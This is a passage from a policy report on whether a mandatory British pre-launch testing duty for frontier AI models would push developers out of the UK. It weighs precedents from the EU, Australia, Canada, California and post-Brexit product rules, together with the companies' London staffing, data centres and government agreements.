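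This difference depends on how Parliament writes the law. Meta complained that it couldn't predict what EU regulators would decide. Developers would have the same complaint about a British duty that set no deadline for AISI or no standard for an acceptable result. The Commons committee's proposed regulator could forbid a launch, much as the Irish regulator halted Meta AI, so the record of delays is more relevant to the committee's scheme than to a simple duty to hand over a model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that overly strict and broad rules could deny people in Britain the benefits of AI while doing little to reduce global risks, but that doing nothing will leave Britain with few tools to protect its citizens from harm.

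More models arrived late or not at all in the EU than in Britain, even though the EU has perhaps six or seven times as many chatbot users, so a small market doesn't always fare worse. Slower and stricter regulators probably explain most of the difference, and the EU's many languages may explain some of it. Developers evidently consider the legal risk in a market as well as the money they can make there.

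Those who expect developers to leave can fairly reply that Britain's data protection law in those years was nearly the same as the EU's, so a company that did the legal work for one could reuse most of it for the other. A British testing duty could be different if AISI demanded tests that no other government wanted, because developers would be doing that work for one small market.

The AI Act deserves more weight than the GDPR in any forecast, because it asks developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. It hasn't visibly kept a frontier model out of the EU since its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone for the first year, and the EU is a much larger market to give up than Britain. The Act also lacks the feature that worries developers most, a check that a model must pass before release. Constantin (2026) pointed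 out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Europe had no such check when OpenAI launched Astra. So there is no evidence yet from the EU or Britain of how a frontier developer responds when a government must test its model before launch.

If a testing duty deterred developers as often as regulation has in Britain so far, it would delay or keep out two or three releases a year, out of the four companies' average of about 47. If the past is a guide, the top-ranked model would not be among them. That estimate is probably too high for a short test with a fixed deadline. It could be too low if the regulator can refuse a launch without having said in advance what it requires, since Meta's main objection in Europe was not knowing what regulators wanted.

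## What companies did under comparable rules

A forecast of how developers would respond to a compulsory British test has to rely on other disputes in which companies threatened to leave. Most of those companies stayed. Those that withdrew something usually dropped one feature or service and kept selling the rest. But governments softened the rule in several of these disputes, so a company that stayed may have got much of what it wanted by threatening to leave.

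One hypothesis is that firms withdraw from a country when a rule would force them to redesign a product they sell worldwide or make payments indefinitely, or when they earn almost nothing there. They usually stay if a rule requires only time and a limited amount of money. A short compulsory test requires only that, so on this hypothesis developers would accept one.

### OpenAI in the EU and Italy

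Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known threat by an AI company to leave over regulation during a visit to London on 24 May 2023. The draft EU AI Act might have classed ChatGPT as "high risk", making it subject to extra safety requirements. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he said, adding that there were technical limits to what was possible (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*).

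Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The Decoder (2023) commented that OpenAI had never intended to hand Google a market of more than 500 million customers. (The EU's population is nearer 450 million.)

Altman withdrew the threat before the rules were final. He had already told Reuters that he had heard the draft would "get pulled back", and the Act that passed in 2024 gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of classing them all as high risk. OpenAI signed the accompanying code of practice in 2025. It therefore stayed under milder rules than those it had objected to, and nobody knows what it would have done under the draft.

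At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. The regulator then listed what the company had to change. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave people a form for objecting to its use in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It restored access on 28 April, four weeks after the block began.

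OpenAI met Italy's conditions with new web pages and some staff time, and didn't have to retrain a model. The Italian regulator fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed and kept ChatGPT on sale in Italy, which has about 59 million people, fewer than Britain.

### Payments for news in Australia and Canada

In January 2021 Mel Silva, who ran Google in Australia, told senators that a proposed law would leave the company "no real choice but to stop making Google Search available". The law would have made Google negotiate payments to news publishers whose articles appeared in its results, with an arbitrator to set the price if they couldn't agree. Google handled about 95% of Australian searches and earned more than A$4 billion a year in the country. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that he didn't respond to threats, and Microsoft offered its own search engine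 as a substitute.

Parliament passed the law that February and Google stayed. By then Google had signed deals with several large publishers, and ministers had amended the bill to make the treasurer consider such deals before applying the code to a platform. No treasurer has applied the code to Google. Google ended up paying publishers regularly, but on terms it had negotiated. Facebook, which faced the same bill, blocked news in Australia for about a week and restored it after ministers agreed to the amendments.

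Canada passed a similar law in June 2023. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there in August and did not restore it when the law took effect in December. Google had threatened to remove news from its Canadian search results, but in November it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, below the C$172 million officials had estimated.

The two companies faced the same law in the same country of 40 million people, so the value of news to each probably explains much of the difference. Meta said news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their feeds, and it could still sell advertisements next to everything else. A search engine that can't find news articles is a much worse product. Google has given up news where it could do so without damaging search. It closed Google News, a separate service, in Spain in 2014 over a compulsory fee and reopened it in 2022 after the law changed.

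### Encryption in Britain

The Online Safety Bill, which Parliament passed in 2023, gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, the power to make messaging services look for images of child abuse. Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Both said they couldn't look for such images without weakening encryption for everyone. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, told the BBC that the company would "absolutely, 100% walk". Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said he would rather see the app blocked in Britain, and pointed out that 98% of its users lived elsewhere.

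By Cathcart's figure, about 2% of WhatsApp's users are in Britain, slightly less than Britain's share of the leading chatbots' users. He wasn't willing to make the app worse for 98% of users to keep the other 2%. But neither company had to choose, because a minister told the Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom would not order scanning until it was technically feasible. Both apps remained available in Britain, although the Act kept the power to order scanning.

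In 2023 Apple warned that it might withdraw services such as FaceTime and iMessage from Britain if surveillance law forced it to weaken them. Early in 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted backups, reportedly including those of users abroad. In February Apple stopped offering new users in Britain Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that prevents even Apple from reading a customer's backups. It also challenged the order in a tribunal. The Trump administration objected too, and said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, though later press reports described a new order limited to British users.

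Apple kept selling iPhones in Britain. Withdrawing the setting cost it very little money and left its British customers less secure than customers elsewhere.

### Websites that blocked British visitors

The Online Safety Act's duties began to apply in March 2025, when websites that host users' posts had to assess the risk of illegal content. Age checks for pornography and some other material followed in July. Breaches can bring fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Several small forums closed or blocked British visitors. Volunteer-run sites with no British income had no financial reason to stay. Civitai, an American site where people share AI image models, blocked Britain in July and cited the legal and financial burden.

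The image-sharing site Imgur blocked British users in September 2025 after a separate investigation into how it handled children's data, although people sometimes add it to this list.

The message board 4chan, which has no British offices, neither left nor complied. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, and 4chan refused to pay and challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court. A frontier developer with British business customers would find this harder, because banks and government departments would be reluctant to buy from a company openly breaking the law.

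Pornhub's withdrawal is more worrying for supporters of a testing duty, because Britain was one of its larger markets. Its owner, Aylo, introduced the age checks on time. But in February 2026 it closed the site to British users who hadn't already verified their age, complaining that visitors had moved to competitors that ignored the law. Losing customers to those competitors cost Aylo much more than the checks did, and AI developers could face the same problem if Britain enforced a testing duty against only some of them.

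### The predictions about California

The closest case involving frontier AI comes from California, where the legislature was close to passing SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut a model down completely. OpenAI (2024) opposed it in a letter, predicting that it would drive "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI also endorsed a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress, that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California.

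The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the first of those moves would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. Developers disagreed about the bill. Anthropic wrote that, after amendments, the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, so nobody found out whether OpenAI's prediction was right.

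SB 53, which California passed a year later, is much lighter. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power, whereas SB 53 covers only developers and drops the shutdown requirement. No frontier developer appears to have withheld a model from California or left the state because of SB 53 since it took effect in January 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 five weeks after the law took effect. In its public policy agenda, OpenAI now lists SB 53 among the state laws it supports.

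Some companies have limited how much the rules affect their work. The blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and takes this as a sign that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real". In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it launched a coding model. OpenAI denied it. Elon Musk's xAI sued California over a different law, on disclosing training data, but kept selling its models there.

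This record is reassuring about disclosure rules but less so about compulsory tests, because SB 53 doesn't require outside testing. California's economy is also a little larger than Britain's, and most leading developers have their headquarters there, so refusing to sell in their home state would be very awkward.

The federal government has gone further than California. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from June 2026, argues that President Trump's supposedly voluntary testing scheme had become a licensing system in practice. It cites that month's stoppage of Anthropic's Fable and reports that OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The author also complains that nobody, including officials, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. Neither company left the United States, but it is their largest market, and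 Washington has power over their staff and headquarters. Britain has much less leverage over either company.

### How well the hypothesis fits

The table lists the main cases. "Untested" means that the company never had to choose, because the government changed the demand or never used its power.

| Case | Demand | Threat or warning | Outcome | Market | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
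| OpenAI in the EU, 2023 | Extra safety duties | Cease operating if unable to comply | Stayed under a milder rule | 450 million people | Untested |
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | Privacy information and age checks | None | Returned after four weeks | 59 million people | Yes |
| Google in Australia, 2021 | Payments to publishers | Close its search engine | Stayed and paid, after amendments | 26 million people | No |
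| Meta in Canada, 2023 | Payments to publishers | Remove news | Removed news, kept everything else | 40 million people | Yes |
| Google in Canada, 2023 | Payments to publishers | Remove news from search | Stayed and paid | 40 million people | No |
| Signal and WhatsApp in the UK, 2023 | Scanning of private messages | Leave or accept a block | Stayed; Ofcom has not ordered scanning | 2% of WhatsApp's users | Untested |
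| Apple in the UK, 2025 | Access to encrypted backups | Withdraw some services | Withdrew one setting | A large iPhone market | Yes |
| Small websites in the UK, 2025 | Risk assessments and age checks | Usually none | Some closed or blocked British users | Almost no revenue | Yes |
| Pornhub in the UK, 2026 | Age checks | None before it complied | Closed to new users | One of its larger markets | No |
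| Developers in California, 2026 | Published safety frameworks | Flight, predicted over the 2024 bill | Stayed | 39 million people | Yes |

The hypothesis fits five of the ten cases and fails in three, and the other two don't really test it. It does worst on recurring payments. Google agreed to pay in both Australia and Canada, while Meta refused in Canada, so a recurring payment alone doesn't predict much.

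The value of what a rule covers is a better guide to whether a company will withdraw it. Meta could do without news and Apple without one security setting, but Google's business depends on search. A developer could withhold a new model and keep selling its old ones, much as Meta kept Facebook running without news. But a flagship model is closer in value to Google's search engine, and only a minor update would be easy to give up.

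None of these companies left a large market altogether. That is some reassurance that ChatGPT and Claude would remain available in Britain, but less reassurance that a bank's security team, for example, wouldn't be stuck with an older model.

The sample is also biased in two opposing directions. It overrepresents companies that made threats or withdrew something, because the many companies that comply quietly with new rules attract little attention. But it also omits threats that persuaded ministers to drop a proposal, because no law followed and there is no outcome to count. Fear of losing investment contributed to the postponement of Labour's AI bill without any public threat from a developer.

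Governments made concessions in the disputes over the AI Act, the two news laws and message scanning. A British government that introduced a testing duty should therefore expect threats aimed at particular clauses. Companies are most likely to actually withdraw over clauses that resemble the encryption orders, where compliance would damage the product everywhere. A clause requiring deep access to a model's internals could be almost as likely to cause a withdrawal if the developer feared a leak.

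### Medicines and product marks after Brexit

Brexit created a separate British approval for products that had needed only a European one. A drug company could apply in Britain later, or not at all, without having to threaten anything.

Until the end of 2020, a new medicine approved through the EU's central procedure could also be sold in Britain. Since then, the company has needed a licence from Britain's own regulator, the MHRA. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, looked at medicines that went through both systems between December 2022 and December 2023. Four received approval in Britain first, 56 (82%) received it later than in the EU, and eight (12%) still had no British approval in March 2024.

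Those figures overstate how much companies neglected Britain. Under one scheme, the MHRA relied on the EU's decision, so companies using the scheme had to get their British licence second. A count of late approvals also doesn't show how long patients waited. Still, Britain is only 2% to 3% of the world medicines market, about the same as its share of chatbot use, and requiring a separate approval for a market of that size clearly led to some gaps.

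The MHRA responded by relying more on other regulators. Since January 2024 it has accepted assessments from the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Singapore as a basis for its own licences. It aims to decide straightforward applications within 60 days and harder ones within 110.

Ministers also backed down on rules for ordinary manufactured goods. The CE mark on a toy or a machine is the maker's declaration that it meets EU safety rules. After Brexit the government created a British equivalent, the UKCA mark, and planned to make it compulsory from January 2022. It postponed the deadline twice, to January 2023 and then to the end of 2024. In August 2023 it announced that Britain would keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely for most of the goods concerned.

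The British requirements were still almost identical to the EU's, so manufacturers would have paid for a second label, and in many cases a second set of tests, without making their products any safer. Britain also had too few approved testing bodies for some products. Foreign firms with small British sales might have decided that selling in Britain wasn't worth the trouble, and British manufacturers that exported to the EU would have needed both marks. The government said that keeping the CE mark, which manufacturers had been requesting for years, would cut costs for business.

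Both episodes lend some support to the flight-risk objection. When Britain set up its own version of a foreign check, products came late or firms complained, and ministers gave in by accepting the foreign one. They can't yet do that for frontier models, because no other government has a compulsory pre-launch test whose results Britain could use, so a British test wouldn't duplicate an existing one.

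A testing duty would cover a handful of developers, whereas thousands of manufacturers used the CE mark, many of which sold very little in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic probably each earn more than half a billion dollars a year from British customers, and both already know AISI's staff. They are much less likely than a small manufacturer to overlook Britain or to find the paperwork too much trouble.

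Delay does more harm to an AI model than to a medicine, however. If a medicine sells for ten years before cheaper copies appear, a six-month wait uses up 5% of that time. A frontier model may last six months or less before its successor arrives, so a one-month wait would use up at least a sixth of its life. Britain would probably miss out on fewer AI models than it did medicines, but it could tolerate only much shorter delays.

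A company may also divert investment over a rule that it can't escape by moving. In September 2025 the American drug company Merck cancelled a £1 billion research centre in London and said that Britain undervalued new medicines. The price the NHS pays for a drug doesn't depend on where the company's laboratories are, so Merck gained no exemption by cancelling. But the decision added to the pressure on ministers, who agreed that December, in a deal with Washington, to pay more for new medicines. Merck had other reasons to cut costs, and drug prices involve far more money than testing an AI model, but a testing duty triggered by supplying a model in Britain could still put research sites at risk.

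### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask for compulsory rules in the United States. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). According to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026), the request included testing protocols, independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". These gates are pre-launch checks, which developers would supposedly leave Britain to avoid.

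The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI backed four California bills at the same time and admitted it had previously declined to endorse some of them. OpenAI's commitments were fairly loose. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that the company named no federal bill, and that one of the California laws it supported, on approving independent evaluators, doesn't oblige any developer to hire one.

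In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Trump's executive order should go further and make testing mandatory for four kinds of risk: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under his proposal, a government agency could block dangerous models or have them withdrawn. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the plan would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by developers that earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research.

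In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) made testing and auditing one of five principles for legislation. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the tests, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. A company that proposes such long delays in its own research would struggle to argue that a British test lasting 20 business days was intolerable in principle.

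Yet a developer that supports a federal American rule may still oppose a separate British one. A federal law would bind all of its American rivals at once, and a single set of tests would cover its largest market. A British test would add work for a few per cent of its sales. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI praised federal regulation and used it as an argument against California's bill, saying that rules about national security belonged in Washington and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation. It could easily make the same argument about a patchwork of national laws.

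A company also risks fairly little by publicly supporting a federal law on mandatory testing while the president opposes one, because it need not expect to face such testing soon. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, more than the Democrats won in November, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Congress may still act, though. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to include more disclosure and audits, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

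The two companies' views on overlapping rules have diverged. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. That suggests he would accept more than one regulator, though he was writing about American states. OpenAI supports state laws only until Congress acts. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it says it wants countries to adopt compatible standards, with the United States in the lead.

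In a February 2026 interview for Hindustan Times' *We endorse the need for global AI regulation*, Lehane described how that might work. He imagined the national AI institutes, including Britain's, gradually agreeing on one standard, as other countries' aviation authorities had followed their American counterpart. In such a system, AISI would mainly be one of several bodies applying a shared test. If Britain required the same evaluation a developer was already doing for Washington or Brussels, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to oppose it without contradicting themselves. But neither has committed to accepting a test with British criteria and a British timetable.

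## Talent and research sites in Britain

Developers' staff in Britain are the main reason to doubt the fourth premise of the flight-risk objection, that nothing else holds developers there. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together employ about 2,400 people in the UK, and all three made plans for more London office space in 2026. No frontier developer appears to have closed a laboratory anywhere because of a frontier AI law. But a company can stop adding staff without closing a laboratory, and published figures would hardly show it.

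### Who works in Britain

Google DeepMind employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. The company doesn't publish how many of them do research. It began as a London start-up, which Google bought in 2014. Google is moving some teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross. On 24 November 2026, it announced a plan to buy 6 Pancras Square in the same district (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*).

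OpenAI said in February 2026 that London, where it had about 30 researchers, would become its largest research hub outside the United States. By April it employed around 200 people in the city, including engineers, policy staff and salespeople, and had secured a 544-seat office that will open in 2027 (RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). The London researchers have worked on GPT-5.2 and on Codex, a tool that writes software. OpenAI says they will also be responsible for parts of its work on training data, evaluation and alignment (making models behave as intended) (Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026)).

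OpenAI has 30 researchers among its 200 staff in London, but it probably does more research there than that share implies, because engineers also help to build models. Ingham reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary put its research and development costs at £117.8 million in 2025, up from £48.2 million in 2024. The 2025 figure equals about 45% of the subsidiary's administrative expenses.

Anthropic had more than 200 London staff in April 2026, including around 60 AI safety researchers, and announced a new office for about 800 people (Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026)). Many of the new seats may go to people who sell or support Claude. The technical share of staff across the company fell from 61% to 56% in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*.

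Meta has an office in the same part of London, and Microsoft opened an AI laboratory in the city in 2024. Neither company appears to publish how many AI staff it has in Britain.

Google DeepMind employs about 2,000 of the 2,400 known staff, so the risk of relocation mostly concerns that company. Diverted investment is more of a risk with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose new offices have room for over 900 people they haven't yet hired.

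### Why a laboratory is hard to move

A developer can copy its code to another country in minutes, but it can't make its researchers follow. They may have children at school, partners with careers or elderly parents nearby. Some supervise students or hold university posts. Visa requirements would slow a move to the United States but probably wouldn't prevent it, because employees who have worked for a company for a year can often get a transfer visa that has no annual cap.

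A developer that ordered a team to California would risk losing some of its best people to a competitor. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have offices or leases in or around King's Cross, so a researcher who refused to go could join a rival and keep much the same commute. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged that his company had hired from Google DeepMind and said it would offer "very competitive" pay.

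Moving the laboratory would be an expensive way to avoid a test. The $15 million test in the earlier example costs about as much as employing five of OpenAI's London staff for a year. Moving also wouldn't remove the duty if it depended on supplying models in Britain.

Buildings tie developers to Britain much less than staff do. OpenAI has leased 88,500 square feet, which would cost about £9 million a year at an assumed rent of £100 per square foot, while it spent £258 million on British staff in 2025. It could probably sublet the space, since NDTV's *US AI Giants Like Anthropic And OpenAI Are Opening Offices In London* describes a shortage of good offices in the city.

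There seems to be no detailed study of how frontier developers choose sites for their laboratories. OpenAI said it chose London for Britain's researchers and universities. Mike Wiseman of the property company British Land said "It's all about talent" (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). But companies tend to praise the places they move to, and Wiseman's company has offices to let. The firms' choices of offices are more convincing evidence. AI firms signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in the whole of 2025, and several chose an expensive district full of competitors, which makes sense if they want to hire each other's staff.

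However, parts of a laboratory can leave Britain despite the talent there. Google moved control of its AI work from London to California during 2025 and 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs its AI research and operations, moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, as did Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important project on AI coding. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave up the lab's daily management to become its chairman and stayed in London (The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, a Bloomberg report).

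Bloomberg's sources blamed slow decisions between teams on two continents, and Google was months late with its most powerful model. Bloomberg's report doesn't mention regulation. According to a Financial Times account summarised in Insider.gr's *Google*, the company also wanted to shift the culture from scientific research to products. Britain had passed no frontier AI law when it lost much of the authority over Gemini, though it kept the laboratory and most of its staff.

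### Office openings before and after frontier rules

Developers have kept expanding in the EU, California and New York since those places adopted frontier rules. If such rules drove laboratories away, developers might be expected to avoid those places.

| Place | Frontier rules | What developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin | EU rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | OpenAI opened an office in 2023, announced 250 more posts in July 2026 and another 200 in October |
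| Paris and Munich | The same EU rules | Anthropic announced offices in both cities in late 2025 |
| California | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Most leading developers already had headquarters there; Google has since gathered its AI leaders in Mountain View |
| New York | RAISE Act, adopted in December 2025 and in force from January 2027 | Anthropic said in July 2026 that it would double its staff to 1,000 |

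Dublin gives the clearest comparison over time. *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a little over 100 employees there in July 2026, about three years after it arrived. The company announced 250 new posts six days before the European Commission gained the power to fine developers, then added another 200 and an applied AI laboratory ten weeks after that power took effect (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). The expansion includes research and engineering as well as business posts (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow*).

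The American examples support the same conclusion. Google moved its AI leaders from a country with no frontier law to a state that has one. When Anthropic leased a 16-storey building in New York, the city already had the company's largest office outside its San Francisco headquarters (TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*).

This doesn't prove that the rules had no effect. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing so fast that they would probably have hired in most large cities whatever the law, and they might have hired more in Dublin without the AI Act. Companies also plan offices long before they announce them. Ireland has low corporate tax and an English-speaking workforce, and either could outweigh a modest regulatory cost.

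Rules can create some jobs. Anthropic's *New offices in Paris and Munich expand European presence* describes the offices as hubs for commercial growth, partnerships and "policy collaboration", so the company evidently wanted to be near European officials as well as customers.

The comparison also can't show how developers would respond to a duty based on location, because the EU and the American states apply their rules to developers that supply models or do business there.

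The recent expansion in London is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their offices in April 2026, after ministers had shelved the AI bill, so they may have expected no binding testing duty. Google announced its plan to buy 6 Pancras Square six days after the Commons committee called for a regulator that could block launches. But Google had probably been negotiating for months, and it may not have expected ministers to accept the recommendation.

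### Data centres and the electricity grid

A data centre needs few staff once it is running, so it doesn't have to be near a pool of researchers. It needs large amounts of affordable electricity, a grid connection and planning permission. Decisions about data centres are therefore poor evidence of what would happen to laboratories.

In September 2025 OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the London company Nscale announced Stargate UK, a plan to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain. OpenAI would consider taking up to 8,000 specialised chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. In April 2026 it paused the project and said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" were right (City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*). OpenAI doesn't appear to have restarted the project.

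The regulatory concern was mainly about copyright. Ministers had planned to let developers train on copyrighted work without permission, then retreated in March 2026 after musicians and other artists objected. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* quotes Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, calling it "laughable" to cite regulation when Europe had similar copyright problems. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought the stated concerns were real but that OpenAI was also limiting its risks before a stock market listing and perhaps putting pressure on ministers. No one had lodged a planning application for the expansion at Cobalt Park, the only site the companies had named.

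Another reason copyright is a weak explanation is that the dispute was about training models, whereas Stargate UK was meant to run them for British users. OpenAI had also dropped a data-centre expansion in Texas the month before it paused Stargate UK, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*. It announced its new London office within days of the pause. Energy costs and OpenAI's own finances explain these decisions better than a general dislike of British rules.

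A second project, the £2 billion data centre Nscale is building at Loughton in Essex, may not get enough electricity until the 2030s because of delays to its grid connection (Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026)). Microsoft, its main tenant and only publicly announced customer, pulled out in October 2026 (Collins (2026), *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*).

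Nscale has found customers for its American sites. In August Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on computing capacity at Nscale's campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reports that by October the companies were discussing a second deal of the same size. There is no evidence that Anthropic considered a British site for the first deal, but Britain could hardly have competed for it without enough electricity.

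A testing duty could discourage companies from building data centres in Britain if it depended on where a model was trained or run. It would not affect electricity prices or the wait for a grid connection.

### Start-ups and American capital

Start-ups have a different reason to leave, which is funding. In October 2026 Stephen Bennington, who runs the Bristol robotics company Q5D, said an American investor had offered it $5 million if it moved its headquarters to the United States (Bennington, in *I turned down $5m to move my business to America*). He refused because the engineering team was in Bristol, and moving would probably have meant losing important people and rebuilding at much higher cost. Q5D eventually raised the money elsewhere, but he warned that other founders might not have that choice.

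Bennington's account shows that a skilled team can keep a company in Britain even when someone offers it money to leave. But it is only one case, and founders who accepted such offers are less likely to write about them in the British press. Bennington asked the government for better access to finance and did not mention AI regulation.

Far more capital is available in the United States than in Britain. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, or about 13 times as much per person in the United States, according to Stanford University figures cited in *The Frontier AI Scale-Up Problem* (Roupakia, 2026). The data company Dealroom puts British AI funding that year at $8.2 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*, which would still leave a very wide gap.

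British companies depend more on foreign investors as they grow. Overseas investors led 68% of funding deals worth between £50 million and £100 million in companies that grew out of British universities, and 78% of larger deals. A foreign lead investor may want the company to have an American parent. The start-up would then keep its British jobs, but its headquarters and some of its decisions would move abroad, much as happened at Google DeepMind.

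A testing duty with a high threshold would add little to this pressure, since companies like Q5D don't train frontier models. Some start-ups might gain if a large developer left. Constantin reports that American companies are bidding up the pay of researchers whom British start-ups also want to hire, so a departure would make hiring easier, at least for a while.

### The next hundred posts

Those who fear that a testing duty would push developers away could be right even if no laboratory closes. A developer could keep its London office open but hire its next hundred researchers abroad. Nobody would lose a job, and ministers could still describe the company as committed to Britain.

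The loss would still be substantial. OpenAI's British staff earned an average salary of about £794,000 in 2025, so losing a hundred similar posts would cost the Treasury about £34 million a year in income tax, excluding tax on share awards. Britain would also have fewer experienced researchers who might later start companies or join AISI.

If OpenAI filled only 444 of the 544 seats in its new office, its London workforce would still have more than doubled from 200, and newspapers would report the growth. Anthropic announced an expansion in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in September 2026, and outsiders cannot tell whether any of the jobs there might otherwise have gone to London.

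Company accounts would show changes only after a long delay. OpenAI's British accounts for 2025, which give average staff numbers and research costs, reached the press in October 2026. If the company slowed its hiring in early 2028, its accounts might not show this until autumn 2029. The accounts also do not cover hiring in other countries.

London's share of a developer's worldwide research staff would be a better measure than the number of staff there. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Eight hundred London staff would be 15% of that workforce, but only 8% if the company grew to 10,000. The share should count only researchers, because sales hiring could hide a fall in research staff. It would also help to know where the leaders of major projects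 work, since headcounts alone would have missed much of what changed at Google DeepMind.

Outsiders could collect some of this evidence now by recording the vacancies each developer advertises every month, by city and type of work. They would need to start well before Parliament passed a law, because companies might change their plans as soon as they expected one. Companies' lists of possible sites would be better evidence, but they are private, and a developer that wanted concessions might exaggerate how close it came to choosing another country.

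Researchers would learn most from vacancies by comparing them across cities. If OpenAI's research vacancies rose by 10% in London in the year after a duty became law and by 50% in Dublin and New York, the duty would be one possible cause of the gap. If its sales vacancies in London grew as fast as those elsewhere, the problem would more likely lie in doing research in Britain than in selling models there, though a local shortage of researchers would produce the same pattern.

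## Government partnerships and pressure from Washington

The fourth premise of the flight-risk objection also covers government partnerships. These tie developers to Britain much more loosely than staff do, because most of the published agreements are not legally binding. Washington has more power over the same companies. In 2026, when Britain had no testing duty, Washington's decisions cut British users off from two of Anthropic's models and probably kept AISI from testing a third.

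### What the agreements commit each side to

Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first of three memoranda on 13 February 2025. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the government and Anthropic agreed to explore AI tools for online public services and to continue joint research with AISI on security risks. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, is similar but adds possible work on data centres and a programme for sharing technical information with AISI. Both memoranda state that they are voluntary and not legally binding.

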